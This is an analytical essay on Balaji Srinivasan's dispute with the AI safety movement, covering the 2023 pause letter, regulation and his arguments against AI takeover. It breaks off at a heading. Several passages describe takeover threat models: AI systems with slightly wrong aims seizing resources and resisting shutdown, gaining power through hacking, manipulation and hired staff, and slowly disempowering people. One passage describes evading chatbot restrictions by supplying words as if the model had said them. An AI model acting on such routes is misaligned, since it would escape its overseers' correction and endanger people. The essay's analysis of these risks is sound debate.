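# Balaji Srinivasan's critique of AI "doomers" and the AI safety movement

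## The 2023 call to pause AI and Srinivasan's answer

Balaji Srinivasan is an American technology investor, founder and writer, and a prominent critic of people he calls AI "doomers", a hostile label for those who think advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Srinivasan does not expect such a catastrophe. He argues that AI systems will need people to keep them running for a long time, that governments want power over AI and care little about its safety, and that campaigners who ask governments to halt or regulate the technology are giving them that power. His targets belong to the AI safety movement, which consists of researchers, charities and campaigners who work to prevent severe harm from AI. They disagree among themselves about pauses, regulation and whether companies should publish their models. The dispute between Srinivasan and the movement became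 public in March 2023, when thousands of people signed a letter asking AI companies to stop training their strongest systems for six months.

Srinivasan worked in machine learning and genomics before he worked in finance. He taught statistics at Stanford, built a robotic genome-sequencing lab, and co-founded Counsyl, which sold genetic tests to couples planning to have children. He later sold a start-up to the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and became its chief technology officer, and he has been a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In his book *The Network State* he argues that online communities can acquire land, govern themselves and eventually win recognition as countries. His arguments about AI reflect this background. He asks what hardware machines would use to take over, which state would enforce a proposed law, and whether that state will last.

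### The argument he rejects

The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe starts with how it is built. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behavior line by line. Nobody can yet tell from those numbers what the system will aim at in a new situation. Almost any aim is easier to reach with more money, more computers and a guarantee of not being shut down, so a system whose aims are slightly wrong has a reason to take resources from people and resist correction. If it is also better than people at planning, science, persuasion and programming, it succeeds, and they may not get a second chance to correct it.

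Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, has made the starkest version of this argument for two decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the argument at length in *Superintelligence*, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *Human Compatible*. They and their allies disagree about the odds and the speed. Yudkowsky long expected a sudden jump in AI ability. Others, such as the researcher Ajeya Cotra, worry more about a slow handover, in which AI systems do more and more of the economy's work until people can no longer follow or steer it.

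The argument depends most on its claim about aims, because that claim is a prediction about what training produces. Nathan Labenz, the podcast host who questioned Srinivasan in The Cognitive Revolution's *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, offered some modest evidence for it. He said OpenAI's models had become far more capable in the roughly four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Developers were also trying to stop their models from saying certain things, but he could still get around those restrictions by supplying a few words as if the model had said them. This bears on whether control is keeping up with capability, though a chatbot that says something rude has not formed a plan and is a long way from causing extinction. Labenz called it only a leading indicator.

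### The letter and the essay

The 2023 call to pause AI was narrower than its reputation. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. During the six months, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make a system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked policymakers for new AI regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell synthetic material from real, liability for harm,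 and public money for safety research. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute added that it was not asking anyone to stop AI research in general or to withdraw products already on the market.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories by March 29. The total had reached 27,565 by early May, and the Future of Life Institute now lists 31,810. The signatories included AI researchers and technology founders. Russell signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. So did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI was releasing popular image generators. Another signatory, Chris Larsen, came from Srinivasan's industry as co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple.

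The blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz), in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, was glad the letter existed but complained that it conflated propaganda and lost jobs with losing control of the future, which needs different remedies. He also thought a six-month pause would barely slow progress, since labs could keep gathering data and refining their existing models. He valued the pause as practice, because companies that had stopped together once might manage it again when it mattered. The signatories wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive. Mowshowitz objected that this standard was close to a ban and compared it with the way American drug and nuclear regulators behave. Srinivasan, who warned of a coming "software FDA", made much the same comparison nine months later. The two held similar views on the dangers of slow, cautious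 regulators but disagreed about whether the risk from AI was large enough to accept those dangers anyway.

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the demand was far too weak. A week after the letter, he published an essay in *Time* magazine, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", which proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. Governments would limit the computing power anyone could use to train a system and track chip sales, with no exception for their own militaries. Countries in the agreement should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country outside it and at some risk of nuclear war. The letter and the essay describe the same danger but propose very different policies. The letter asked companies to pause voluntarily, with government intervention as a fallback, while Yudkowsky wanted an alliance of states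 to enforce a ban, by bombing data centers if necessary.

### Uncle Ted and Uncle Fred

Srinivasan's name is hard to find in the early debate over the letter. On March 31, Labenz and his co-host Erik Torenberg held a debate on it in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI open letter debate, pausers + what scares us*, with two start-up founders, Anton Troynikov and Flo Crivello, as guests. Torenberg's new podcast, Upstream, featured Srinivasan at around the same time, but Torenberg billed the episode, *Balaji Srinivasan on his past and future predictions*, as a conversation about forecasts, the political left and right, and why technology cannot escape politics. Srinivasan's fullest recorded answer to supporters of a pause is his long interview with Labenz, which he dated on air to December 11, 2023.

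There he proposes a new political axis running from "Uncle Ted" to "Uncle Fred". Uncle Ted is Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose mail bombs killed three Americans and injured nearly two dozen more, according to FBI figures in Diggit Magazine's *From Manifesto to Myth*. Uncle Fred is Friedrich Nietzsche, the philosopher of the *Übermensch*, a human being who surpasses present human limits. Srinivasan didn't invent the nickname "Uncle Ted", which young right-wing extremists use fondly online, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. He uses it as an insult. He puts doomers, "decelerators" and people who want economies to shrink on Uncle Ted's side. Uncle Fred's side includes people who want to speed technology up, improve the human body and settle other planets.

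He expects this axis to cut across left and right. On Ted's side, people on the left will object to a technology because it threatens the state, and religious conservatives will object because it offends God. On Fred's side, left libertarians will defend it by saying "it's my body", and right libertarians will say it's their money. He said he had tweeted about the idea years before the fight over AI.

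Srinivasan's argument against Ted Kaczynski draws on human evolution. Following the primatologist Richard Wrangham, he says that cooking moved part of digestion outside the body and freed energy for a larger brain. Clothes replaced fur, and tools replaced claws and fangs. There has never been a purely natural human to go back to, and even a hundred people trying to live off one patch of forest would soon strip it. In a sense, people have been part machine since the stone axe, and Srinivasan sees AI as the next such tool, one that multiplies the ability of whoever directs it.

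This is a pretty good reply to Kaczynski, but it mostly fails to answer the pause letter. The signatories looked forward to "a flourishing future with AI" and asked to delay one line of work in order to reach it. Musk, whose name is near the top of the letter, is an awkward case for Srinivasan, who tells Labenz that the world could have another 20 Elon Musks when he wants to show what a person fused with AI might become. Yudkowsky, too, spent years writing in favor of transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits. Both men are closer to Fred than to Ted by temperament, yet both wanted to slow this particular technology. A single line from Ted to Fred has no place for someone who likes rockets, gene therapy and nuclear power but thinks one machine might kill everyone. The evolutionary argument does not answer that person either, because the worry is that AI will have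 aims of its own, which nobody feared of a stone axe.

Other writers have drawn a similar line but judged the two ends differently. The scholarly article *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* contrasts an "up" politics of transhumanism with a "down" politics. It finds emancipatory ideas in the "down" politics and links the "up" side to authoritarian ideologies and to growing political power. Srinivasan chooses to put the libertarians at Fred's end, but wanting to surpass human limits does not by itself make anyone favor small government.

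### "One step away" from terrorism

Srinivasan's harshest criticism of the pause campaigners comes up as he discusses how an AI could physically kill people. He allows two means, a drone or a person who has "hypnotized themselves by typing into a computer". He calls the second an AI terrorist and adds that this is "kind of where some of the EAs are going", referring to effective altruists, a movement of donors and researchers that has funded much of the work on AI safety. A quarter of an hour later he compares such a person to Al Qaeda and to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and says that "the pause AI people" are one step away from that. He gives no example, and Labenz does not challenge the claim.

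The comparison fails if taken literally, because the killer in Srinivasan's scenario worships an AI and obeys it, while pause campaigners want people to stop building AI. He may have had a better version of the charge in mind, which is that someone who truly believes extinction is close might conclude that the ordinary rules no longer apply.

Yudkowsky had answered a similar objection in the spring, after critics called his *Time* essay an incitement to violence. He wrote on Twitter that all law ultimately rests on force, since people who defy a law go to jail and enforcing a treaty may mean sanctions or war. He said he had spelled this out so that readers could decide whether a treaty was worth using force for. But he distinguished lawful force from private force. He said he thinks many laws against new housing are wrong but does not endorse shooting the city councilor who enforces them.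 He also denied having proposed a nuclear first strike, and said he meant the risk that a nuclear power might retaliate after a conventional attack on its data center. He conceded that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to strike a country that had never signed its treaty, and cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

This answers the terrorism charge, that Yudkowsky's position leads to private killing, better than it answers the worry about war. A reader can accept every distinction he makes and still find the plan appalling. His premises also do not lead to private violence for a practical reason, which is that his plan works only if it stops every large training run in the world. A coalition of states might conceivably do that, but a lone attacker could not, and would discredit the people who were trying. Srinivasan may give the line between lawful and private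 force less weight than most people do, because he regards the US government as malicious as well as incompetent. Yudkowsky also cannot promise that everyone who shares his fear will share his respect for law.

On April 10, 2026, somebody threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a man from Texas. According to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026), he had checked into a hotel in the city four days before the attack, and by June detectives were looking for a young woman who they suspected might have helped him. She had phoned the hotel to ask for a late checkout on his behalf. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, and new details about his mental health came out in court (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's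 SF home*, 2026). *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Hindustan Times, 2026) describes a rise in violent threats against AI companies, including some threats that turned into security incidents.

Srinivasan deserves some credit for saying in 2023 that AI would produce violent people, since by 2026 executives had reason to be afraid. But neither an accusation against one man nor a general rise in threats is evidence for his specific claim that campaigning for a pause leads people to violence. People can hate AI companies over jobs, over electricity bills or for no coherent reason. Moreno-Gama's mental health makes it harder still to link the case to a movement's politics. Even if a court finds that fear of extinction drove the attack, that would be one person, compared with the more than 31,000 who signed the 2023 letter.

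Protest against the companies has also taken milder forms. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026 before police removed them. Sit-ins are illegal, but they have a long history in democratic politics and very little in common with a nerve gas attack.

### After the letter

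No pause followed in 2023. The six months ended in September, and when Srinivasan spoke with Labenz in December, Google had just released Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The institute lists 134,015 signatures for that statement, about four times as many as for the 2023 letter.

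People who build AI systems have also raised the alarm. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, reported in September that a researcher who had just left Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, said the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". A senior colleague publicly agreed. The heads of the leading labs had expressed the same fear at the end of May 2023, when Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. The statement did not call for a pause, but said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

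This makes the Uncle Ted label hard to apply, because someone who builds frontier models for a living is not trying to give up modern technology. It doesn't prove that the fear is correct, since people inside a company can be as wrong as anyone else.

The lab leaders did not specify who should reduce the risk, but the signatories of the March letter had said that governments should make the labs stop if they would not do so themselves. By the end of 2023, Srinivasan was warning about Washington having that kind of power.

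## His charge that AI safety means political control

"They don't care about AI safety. What they care about is AI control," Srinivasan told Labenz. He was talking about governments, and he used "AI control" to mean political power over who may build AI and what it may do. (Engineers use the same phrase for the technical problem of keeping an AI system in check.) His accusation is mostly that safety rules give the state power over computing itself. It tends to get mixed up with another accusation, already popular in Silicon Valley by the time he made his, that companies and officials use the word "safety" as cover for deciding what chatbots may say about politics.

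### "Woke AI"

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and limited its answers, partly to prevent hate and harassment. Users soon found refusals that looked partisan. *'Woke' vs. 'based'* (Daniel, 2023) reported that the chatbot declined to write a poem praising Donald Trump, saying it gave only neutral answers, but wrote one praising Joe Biden. The journalist Aaron Sibarium asked whether it would be acceptable to say a racial slur to stop an atomic bomb from going off. According to AlterNet, ChatGPT answered that it never would be, and Musk called this "concerning."

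Critics called this "woke AI", meaning chatbots trained to answer, or decline to answer, in line with left-wing views. Musk had already written on December 16, 2022, that training an AI to be woke, "in other words, lie", was deadly. In February 2023 his associate David Sacks, an investor who later advised President Trump, complained that OpenAI's "safety layer" was very biased, as quoted in *Elon Musk Allegedly Forming New AI Venture To Take On 'Woke' ChatGPT*. That June the investor Marc Andreessen attacked the "thought police" in a long manifesto. *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen* (Gordon, 2023) notes that Andreessen accepted some limits on speech, such as a ban on inciting violence, but thought that moderating even terrible content would lead to demands for more moderation. He gave no specific example of AI censorship that had gone too far.

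The answer about the bomb was bad, and the complaint about the poem was fair. But a company made these choices about its own product, and no safety law required them. Jonathan Greenblatt, who runs the Anti-Defamation League, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, told CNBC that AI firms should disclose what data they train on, who does the work and how they test the results. Such disclosure would help conservatives who suspect bias as much as it would help anyone else.

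Srinivasan's own words from those weeks criticize the establishment's competence, not whether a chatbot will praise Trump. On December 10, 2022, he recommended Samuel Hammond's *Before the flood* (2022), an essay on the future of AI, but added that it did not go far enough. He wrote, "We're asking priests to steer a rocket ship," arguing that the establishment was not selected for skill with numbers and that a four-year election cycle was too slow for a technology that advanced daily.

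A year later, he came closer to the "woke AI" quarrel when he told Labenz that OpenAI and DeepMind were "Blue AI" and that Musk's chatbot Grok, or the community around it, might become "Red AI". He said China would have its own AI, and so would people outside the reach of either government. The colors come from his map of American politics, where Blue is the liberal tribe, Red the Republican one and Gray the technology industry. The New Republic's *The Tech Baron Seeking to Purge San Francisco of "Blues"* describes his vision of Gray-controlled zones in the city that would welcome Reds and exclude Blues.

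Srinivasan uses the labels to identify a developer's tribe rather than to measure a model's opinions, and he cited no tests of those opinions. The tribes have also mixed more than the colors suggest. Justen notes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Steve Bannon and Elizabeth Warren ended up on the same side of an AI bill. Srinivasan seems to have noticed the danger of such alliances, since Turner credits him in *2028* with warning fellow technology leaders that Red and Blue might unite against them.

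When Labenz said that he didn't much care whether an AI said something offensive, Srinivasan agreed at once. "That's not world ending," he said. "Who cares?" He is more careful here than some of his allies. The Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* treats the whole movement as a scheme for automated censorship. People inside the movement had worried about this confusion. A commenter on *Public facing censorship is safety theater*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, warned that researchers thought they were reducing the risk of extinction while the public thought they were automating partisan censorship.

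The clearest case of a government putting political conditions on chatbots came from an administration that had spent its first months removing safety rules. On July 23, 2025, Trump announced an AI Action Plan with three executive orders, one of them against "woke AI", according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. Under that order, federal agencies should buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and the text singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. Companies may still sell the public whatever they like, but a firm that wants government contracts has a reason to adjust the model it sells to everyone, because maintaining a separate version costs money. Anyone who predicted in 2023 that politicians would try to shape what chatbots say was right, though safety was not the pretext.

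### From "useful idiots" to a "software FDA"

Srinivasan's larger argument begins with the claim that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors, journalists, screenwriters and bureaucrats. Many of them have a license or a union, most are Blue in his telling, and he expects them to demand protection. He concedes that the safety argument is "a whole separate thing", but says that "it's going to be used". He calls people who sincerely fear AI "useful idiots", meaning that they naively help somebody else's cause.

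Economists have a politer version of this charge. Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because the bans were good for business. The theory can apply to AI safety even if everyone in the movement is sincere, which makes it more plausible than a conspiracy. It also leaves open whether the movement is right about the dangers of AI.

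Srinivasan expects that once the state has a foothold, its rules will grow into a "software FDA". The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, and he fears that programmers, who need no license today, will eventually need permission to set up a server. He says a slippery slope is "literally how things work" and gives the first federal income tax form as an example. The tax did grow that way. In 1913 less than 1 percent of Americans paid it, and the top rate was 7 percent. World War I had pushed the top rate to 77 percent by 1918, and by 1945 most workers were paying the tax.

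His second precedent is nuclear technology. He argues that fear-driven rules in the early 1970s left the United States with nuclear bombs but without the cheap power it could have had. He blames the principle that radiation exposure should be as low as is reasonably achievable, because regulators can keep adding safety measures until a reactor loses its cost advantage. He also tells Labenz that "we don't have nuclear submarines", although all US Navy submarines run on reactors. He probably meant civilian submarines, in which case the example supports his argument, since the state kept the technology for its own military.

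The record of nuclear controls is more mixed. Nuclear plants still supply nearly a fifth of American electricity, and France, with a powerful central state and a strict regulator, gets about two-thirds of its electricity from them. The controls also had benefits. John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and there are nine today. Someone who thinks advanced AI resembles a bomb more than a power plant will consider those benefits worth the losses.

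The comparison has another weakness, which a reader pointed out at Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with people who follow AI. Enriching uranium is an industrial process that no household needs, whereas AI chips are improved versions of parts that billions of people already own. Another reader feared losing the right to buy a useful home computer. Someone replied that governments could restrict the specialized chips and leave a wide margin below them, but admitted that people would push against the limit once it existed. If chips are harder to control than uranium, rules on them have to be either easier to evade or more intrusive, and Srinivasan can object to both.

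His third precedent is virus research. Labenz had suggested that the most common near-term reason for limiting AI was the risk that someone would use it to engineer a pandemic. Srinivasan answered that the American and Chinese governments were themselves "credibly alleged" to have engineered one, because the United States had funded work in Wuhan, and that nobody had been punished. He said that putting them in charge of preventing pandemics would be "the ultimate fox guarding the henhouse".

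American money did reach the Wuhan Institute of Virology through a research grant, but nobody has produced decisive evidence of where the COVID-19 virus came from. The CIA and the FBI lean toward a lab accident, while many virologists favor spread from animals at a market. Srinivasan may be right about the origin, but people who believe in a lab leak usually want tighter limits on dangerous experiments, and Trump ordered such limits in May 2025. Labenz said that if a few government labs have handled gain-of-function research badly, it doesn't follow that every home should get a kit for it. Srinivasan conceded the logic ("just because a is bad does not mean that b is good") but repeated that asking Washington or Beijing for help was an extremely bad option.

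Srinivasan explains his opponents' trust in government as a kind of religion, in which secular people have replaced God with "GOV". Democrats, he says, worship a state with infinite money that can care for everybody, Republicans worship a military that can blow anybody up, and both are praying to a dead god. The joke may describe some people. But campaigners can think a government mediocre and still turn to it because nobody else can make a company stop, and Srinivasan himself says that any binding policy needs "guys with guns".

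### The 2023 executive order

His main evidence for a coming software FDA was an executive order that President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, six weeks before the interview. The order set a compute threshold, under which a legal duty applied if training used more than 10^26 operations. Srinivasan called it the "640K of compute is enough for everyone" order, after a remark about computer memory wrongly attributed to Bill Gates, and imagined its defenders saying that it was "only" a compute ban.

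A company planning to train a model above the threshold had to tell the government about the training, how it was protecting the finished model from theft, and what its safety tests had found. The company did not have to wait for permission, and no amount of computation was banned.

The threshold was also very high. Suppose one advanced chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Then:

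- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 seconds ÷ 3,600 = about 69 million chip-hours
- 69 million chip-hours × $2 an hour = roughly $140 million

Ten thousand such chips would need more than nine months. A company that can pay for this can also afford to fill in a report, and small developers would not have had to file one. This is the usual reply to the charge that safety rules crush small firms, and it was correct for general-purpose models in 2023.

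Srinivasan, whose background is in genomics, could have cited the order's exception for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It set their threshold at 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general one. By the same arithmetic, training a model at that threshold costs about $140,000, which a university lab or a small start-up can afford. Where officials feared a particular danger, the order already covered developers much smaller than the largest companies.

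Falling computing costs strengthen his slippery-slope argument, even if politicians never tighten the rules. If the price of computation halves every two years, the $140 million training run would cost about $4.4 million after one decade and $137,000 after two. A fixed threshold would then cover small businesses. Officials could raise it, and the order did direct the Commerce Department to update its technical conditions regularly. But developers also keep learning to get the same ability from less computation. If a certain ability makes a model dangerous, a regulator who raises the threshold exempts models with that ability, and one who wants to keep covering them must lower the threshold year after year, bringing the rules closer to ordinary users. This is the best argument for Srinivasan's view of compute rules, and it doesn't assume that anyone acts in bad faith.

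One way to avoid this problem is to regulate large companies instead of large models. Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of Trump's AI Action Plan, favors this approach, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him. Ball also thinks concentrated power is a bigger problem than rogue AI, but he does not reject every safety law. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025, after seeing what newer reasoning models could do.

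Federal regulation loosened after the next election, contrary to the slippery-slope prediction. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after it was signed, and the reporting duty never became a licensing system. Elsewhere the record is mixed. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the level in Biden's order, while California's SB 53 kept 10^26 and reserved its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

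### Too weak to regulate, strong enough to strangle

Srinivasan describes the US government as a failure that cannot clean the streets of San Francisco. He says it spent $100 billion on a California railway without laying any track, though that figure is closer to the projected cost of the whole line than to the amount spent. He also says this government is about to choke the life out of AI, which looks hard to reconcile with his description of it as a failure.

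Srinivasan answers that Washington will have "more power over fewer people". In his view, it can no longer impose its will on Russia or China and is losing the ability to do so in India, Texas and Florida, but it can still crush anyone who stays within reach. Others would then profit from the modern AI invented in San Francisco, much as they did from the personal computer work at Xerox's research center. His answer is coherent, since many declining states have treated their own people harshly while having little power abroad.

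If developers can simply leave, however, the accusation changes. The rules are then a damaging mistake by one shrinking jurisdiction, and they don't centralize power over AI worldwide. They seriously threaten freedom only if Washington controls something that others can't easily do without. In practice it does, because the leading American labs are still at the frontier. This also makes regulation more likely to work than Srinivasan allows.

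His distrust of this particular government is also a reason to keep rules narrow, give them expiry dates and let courts overturn them. To justify having no rules at all, he needs the further claim that the danger is small. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, an interview with the AI safety researcher David Krueger, has a fairer version of the objection. The interviewer grants that a doomsday is possible but says that when basic freedoms are at stake, people who want the state to intervene must show how the disaster would happen. That is a reasonable burden of proof, and it doesn't assume that nobody can meet it.

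Centralization also has causes other than regulation. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) compares today's AI systems with the IBM mainframes of the 1960s. Developers make AI more intelligent by adding computing power, data and electricity, so it is moving into ever larger data centers, whereas personal computers in the 1970s moved computing onto smaller machines. A few companies could therefore end up in charge even in a country with no AI law.

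### The Pentagon and Congress

Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop two of them, the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration then told federal agencies to stop using Claude and labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Ball and the political scientist Yascha Mounk discussed the clash and why the capacity for mass domestic surveillance makes AI so hard to govern. Dispatches predicted that the government would have to back down because its own systems and those of its suppliers already depended heavily on Claude.

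Of the events since 2023, this one best supports Srinivasan's claim about AI control, because a government tried to punish a company for keeping safety limits that got in the government's way. But the officials used their power as a customer and needed no safety law. The company that resisted them also grew out of the safety movement, whose members are, in Srinivasan's account, the state's useful idiots.

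The two limits also protect checks on state power that a libertarian should care about. Fisher argues in *Liberty by Design* that governments depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. Most soldiers will not fire on civilians, and an official who sees a crime can tell the press. An automated army or agency would lose those checks. Someone who shares Srinivasan's fear of the state could reasonably want more safety rules like these, aimed at the government itself.

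Congress, meanwhile, has moved closer to his software FDA than Biden did. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). All three would put a frontier AI regulator inside the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, as the FDA does for drugs. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials demand limits on how fast capabilities grow. None of the three has passed, but Srinivasan can still say he saw in 2023 where the argument was heading.

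Sacks has a different explanation of who benefits. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed mandatory testing and a government power to block risky training in November 2026, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026). He meant that an industry's big firms use the state to keep out rivals, whereas Srinivasan thinks the state is using the safety movement and that regulation will hurt the companies that lobbied for it. Both could be partly true, but they predict different things. If Sacks is right, the final law should cost Anthropic and OpenAI little and be painful for newcomers. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to outsiders, and it would be strange for a monopolist to ask for that. But a long approval process could suit a rich company well.

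## His December 2023 case that AI cannot kill everyone

Srinivasan's case against AI rules is much stronger if AI poses little danger, and he spent a good part of his interview with Labenz arguing that the danger is small. When Labenz asked how sure he was that AI would be a normal technology, Srinivasan listed practical and physical obstacles to a machine takeover, plus two mathematical ones, from chaos theory and cryptography, that he developed further in 2025. He complained that Yudkowsky's writing was "extremely theoretical and not empirical". Srinivasan had filled a genome-sequencing lab with robots a decade earlier, and he remembered how hard it was to turn a computer's output into something that worked on a lab bench.

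Srinivasan's conclusion was more cautious than his tone. Of an AI that could survive without people, he said "I can't say it's completely impossible", and he guessed that the world might have enough internet-connected drones in 5, 10 or 15 years (between the end of 2028 and the end of 2038). Some of his opponents make predictions over a much longer period. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* that humanity will permanently lose power to AI by 2100, possibly through extinction. A shortage of robots in 2023 is weak evidence against that. For the obstacles Srinivasan lists to count strongly against this prediction, they would have to last, and some look more durable than others.

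### What would do the killing

Srinivasan thinks stories about killer AI skip over the actuator, the device or person through which a computer's output has a physical effect. "I hit enter. What kills me?" he asked, and he allowed only two answers, an "AI terrorist" or a drone or robot under the AI's command. He said that people already know how to deal with terrorists and that in 2023 there were far too few robots to kill everyone.

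The two answers leave out people who are just doing a job. A program with a bank account can rent a building, order parts and hire staff by email, and the staff don't need to worship it or know what the parts are for. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky lists hacking, manipulation and making money quickly among the ways AIs could gain power. He adds that AIs wouldn't need to be superintelligent to be dangerous, because roughly human abilities would be enough.

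Labenz instead pointed to habitat loss. People hunted some large animals to extinction with spears, but they have caused most recent extinctions by taking land and resources for their own purposes until a species had nowhere to live. AI systems pursuing their own ends might do the same to people.

Srinivasan replied that this was "within normal world". He said some people working with AI would outcompete others, who would lose their jobs. Labenz pressed him with two results from that year. In a Google DeepMind study of difficult medical cases, the AI did better alone than doctors did with its help. At the chip company NVIDIA, researchers had GPT-4 write the scoring rules for training a robot hand to twirl a pencil, and its rules worked better than those of human experts. Labenz suggested that if people add nothing even as assistants, they may no longer be needed in the economy. Srinivasan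 said he expected something similar, or at least "massive economic disruption". But he compared it to the decline of farming, which employed about 40 percent of Americans in 1900. Their descendants found work in factories and then in offices.

Labenz had described a way humans could die out through economics, so Srinivasan's reply that it was only economics doesn't answer him. Normal economic activity can destroy a species' habitat, as when a palm-oil plantation replaces an orangutan's forest. Farmhands found other work because factories still needed people, but once tractors and trucks took over the pulling, few owners had a reason to breed more horses and mules. Their number in the United States fell from roughly 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. The farming graph doesn't show whether people are now in the position of the farmhands or the horses.

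A better reply would have been that people, unlike horses, own land, vote and can cut the power, so they would have to lose their hold on governments and companies before anyone could starve them out. Some researchers expect this to happen. One, who co-wrote the paper "Gradual Disempowerment" and is quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, thinks extinction could come slowly as well as through a sudden revolt, and considers such an outcome more likely than not. That estimate seems high, given how many steps there are at which people could object. Labenz agreed that job losses were "not existential unto itself", to which Srinivasan said "Bingo". But Labenz's concession was about unemployment, and he was worried about who would be in charge afterward.

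The habitat argument also depends on AIs having aims that leave no room for people. *The problem* (2025), from Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, says humans could not survive in most states of the world that a superintelligence might try to bring about. That would settle the question if training picked aims at random, but developers select for good behavior. The dispute is over how much of that behavior persists in situations they never tested.

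### Robots since 2023

Srinivasan's second actuator has changed a lot since the interview. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practiced a task five times, kept only its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra never failed at the toy piano, the abacus or the light industrial task of fitting a part onto a cart delivered by a conveyor. All the models did badly at housework. In 90 attempts, they got a total of five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

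Tests on real hardware show similar results. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, covers tests in which the robotics company XDOF ran a two-armed robot through 16 tasks, 30 times each. Astra succeeded 41.2 percent of the time, up from 19.6 percent for its predecessor two months earlier. It also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done.

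In 2023 Srinivasan found it "hard to believe" that anyone could build a good command language for drones without data from a large number of drone flights. That was a sensible guess, but it now looks wrong. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), general-purpose language models hold the top two places on the company's index of robot control, ahead of every system designed for robots. OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained on some robot data, but they didn't need their own robot fleets to achieve these results.

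He is still right that there are too few robots. He said an AI supporting itself would need hundreds of millions of them to mine ore and build data centers, and factories worldwide had fewer than five million industrial robots in 2024. Playground also finds that robots remain slow and fail at most real tasks. The shortage of robots will take years to fix, but robots are gaining skill faster than he expected. His figure may also be too high, because it assumes the AI has to replace human labor all at once. An AI that could pay people to build the first robot factories would need far fewer robots to begin with.

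### The off switch and Bitcoin

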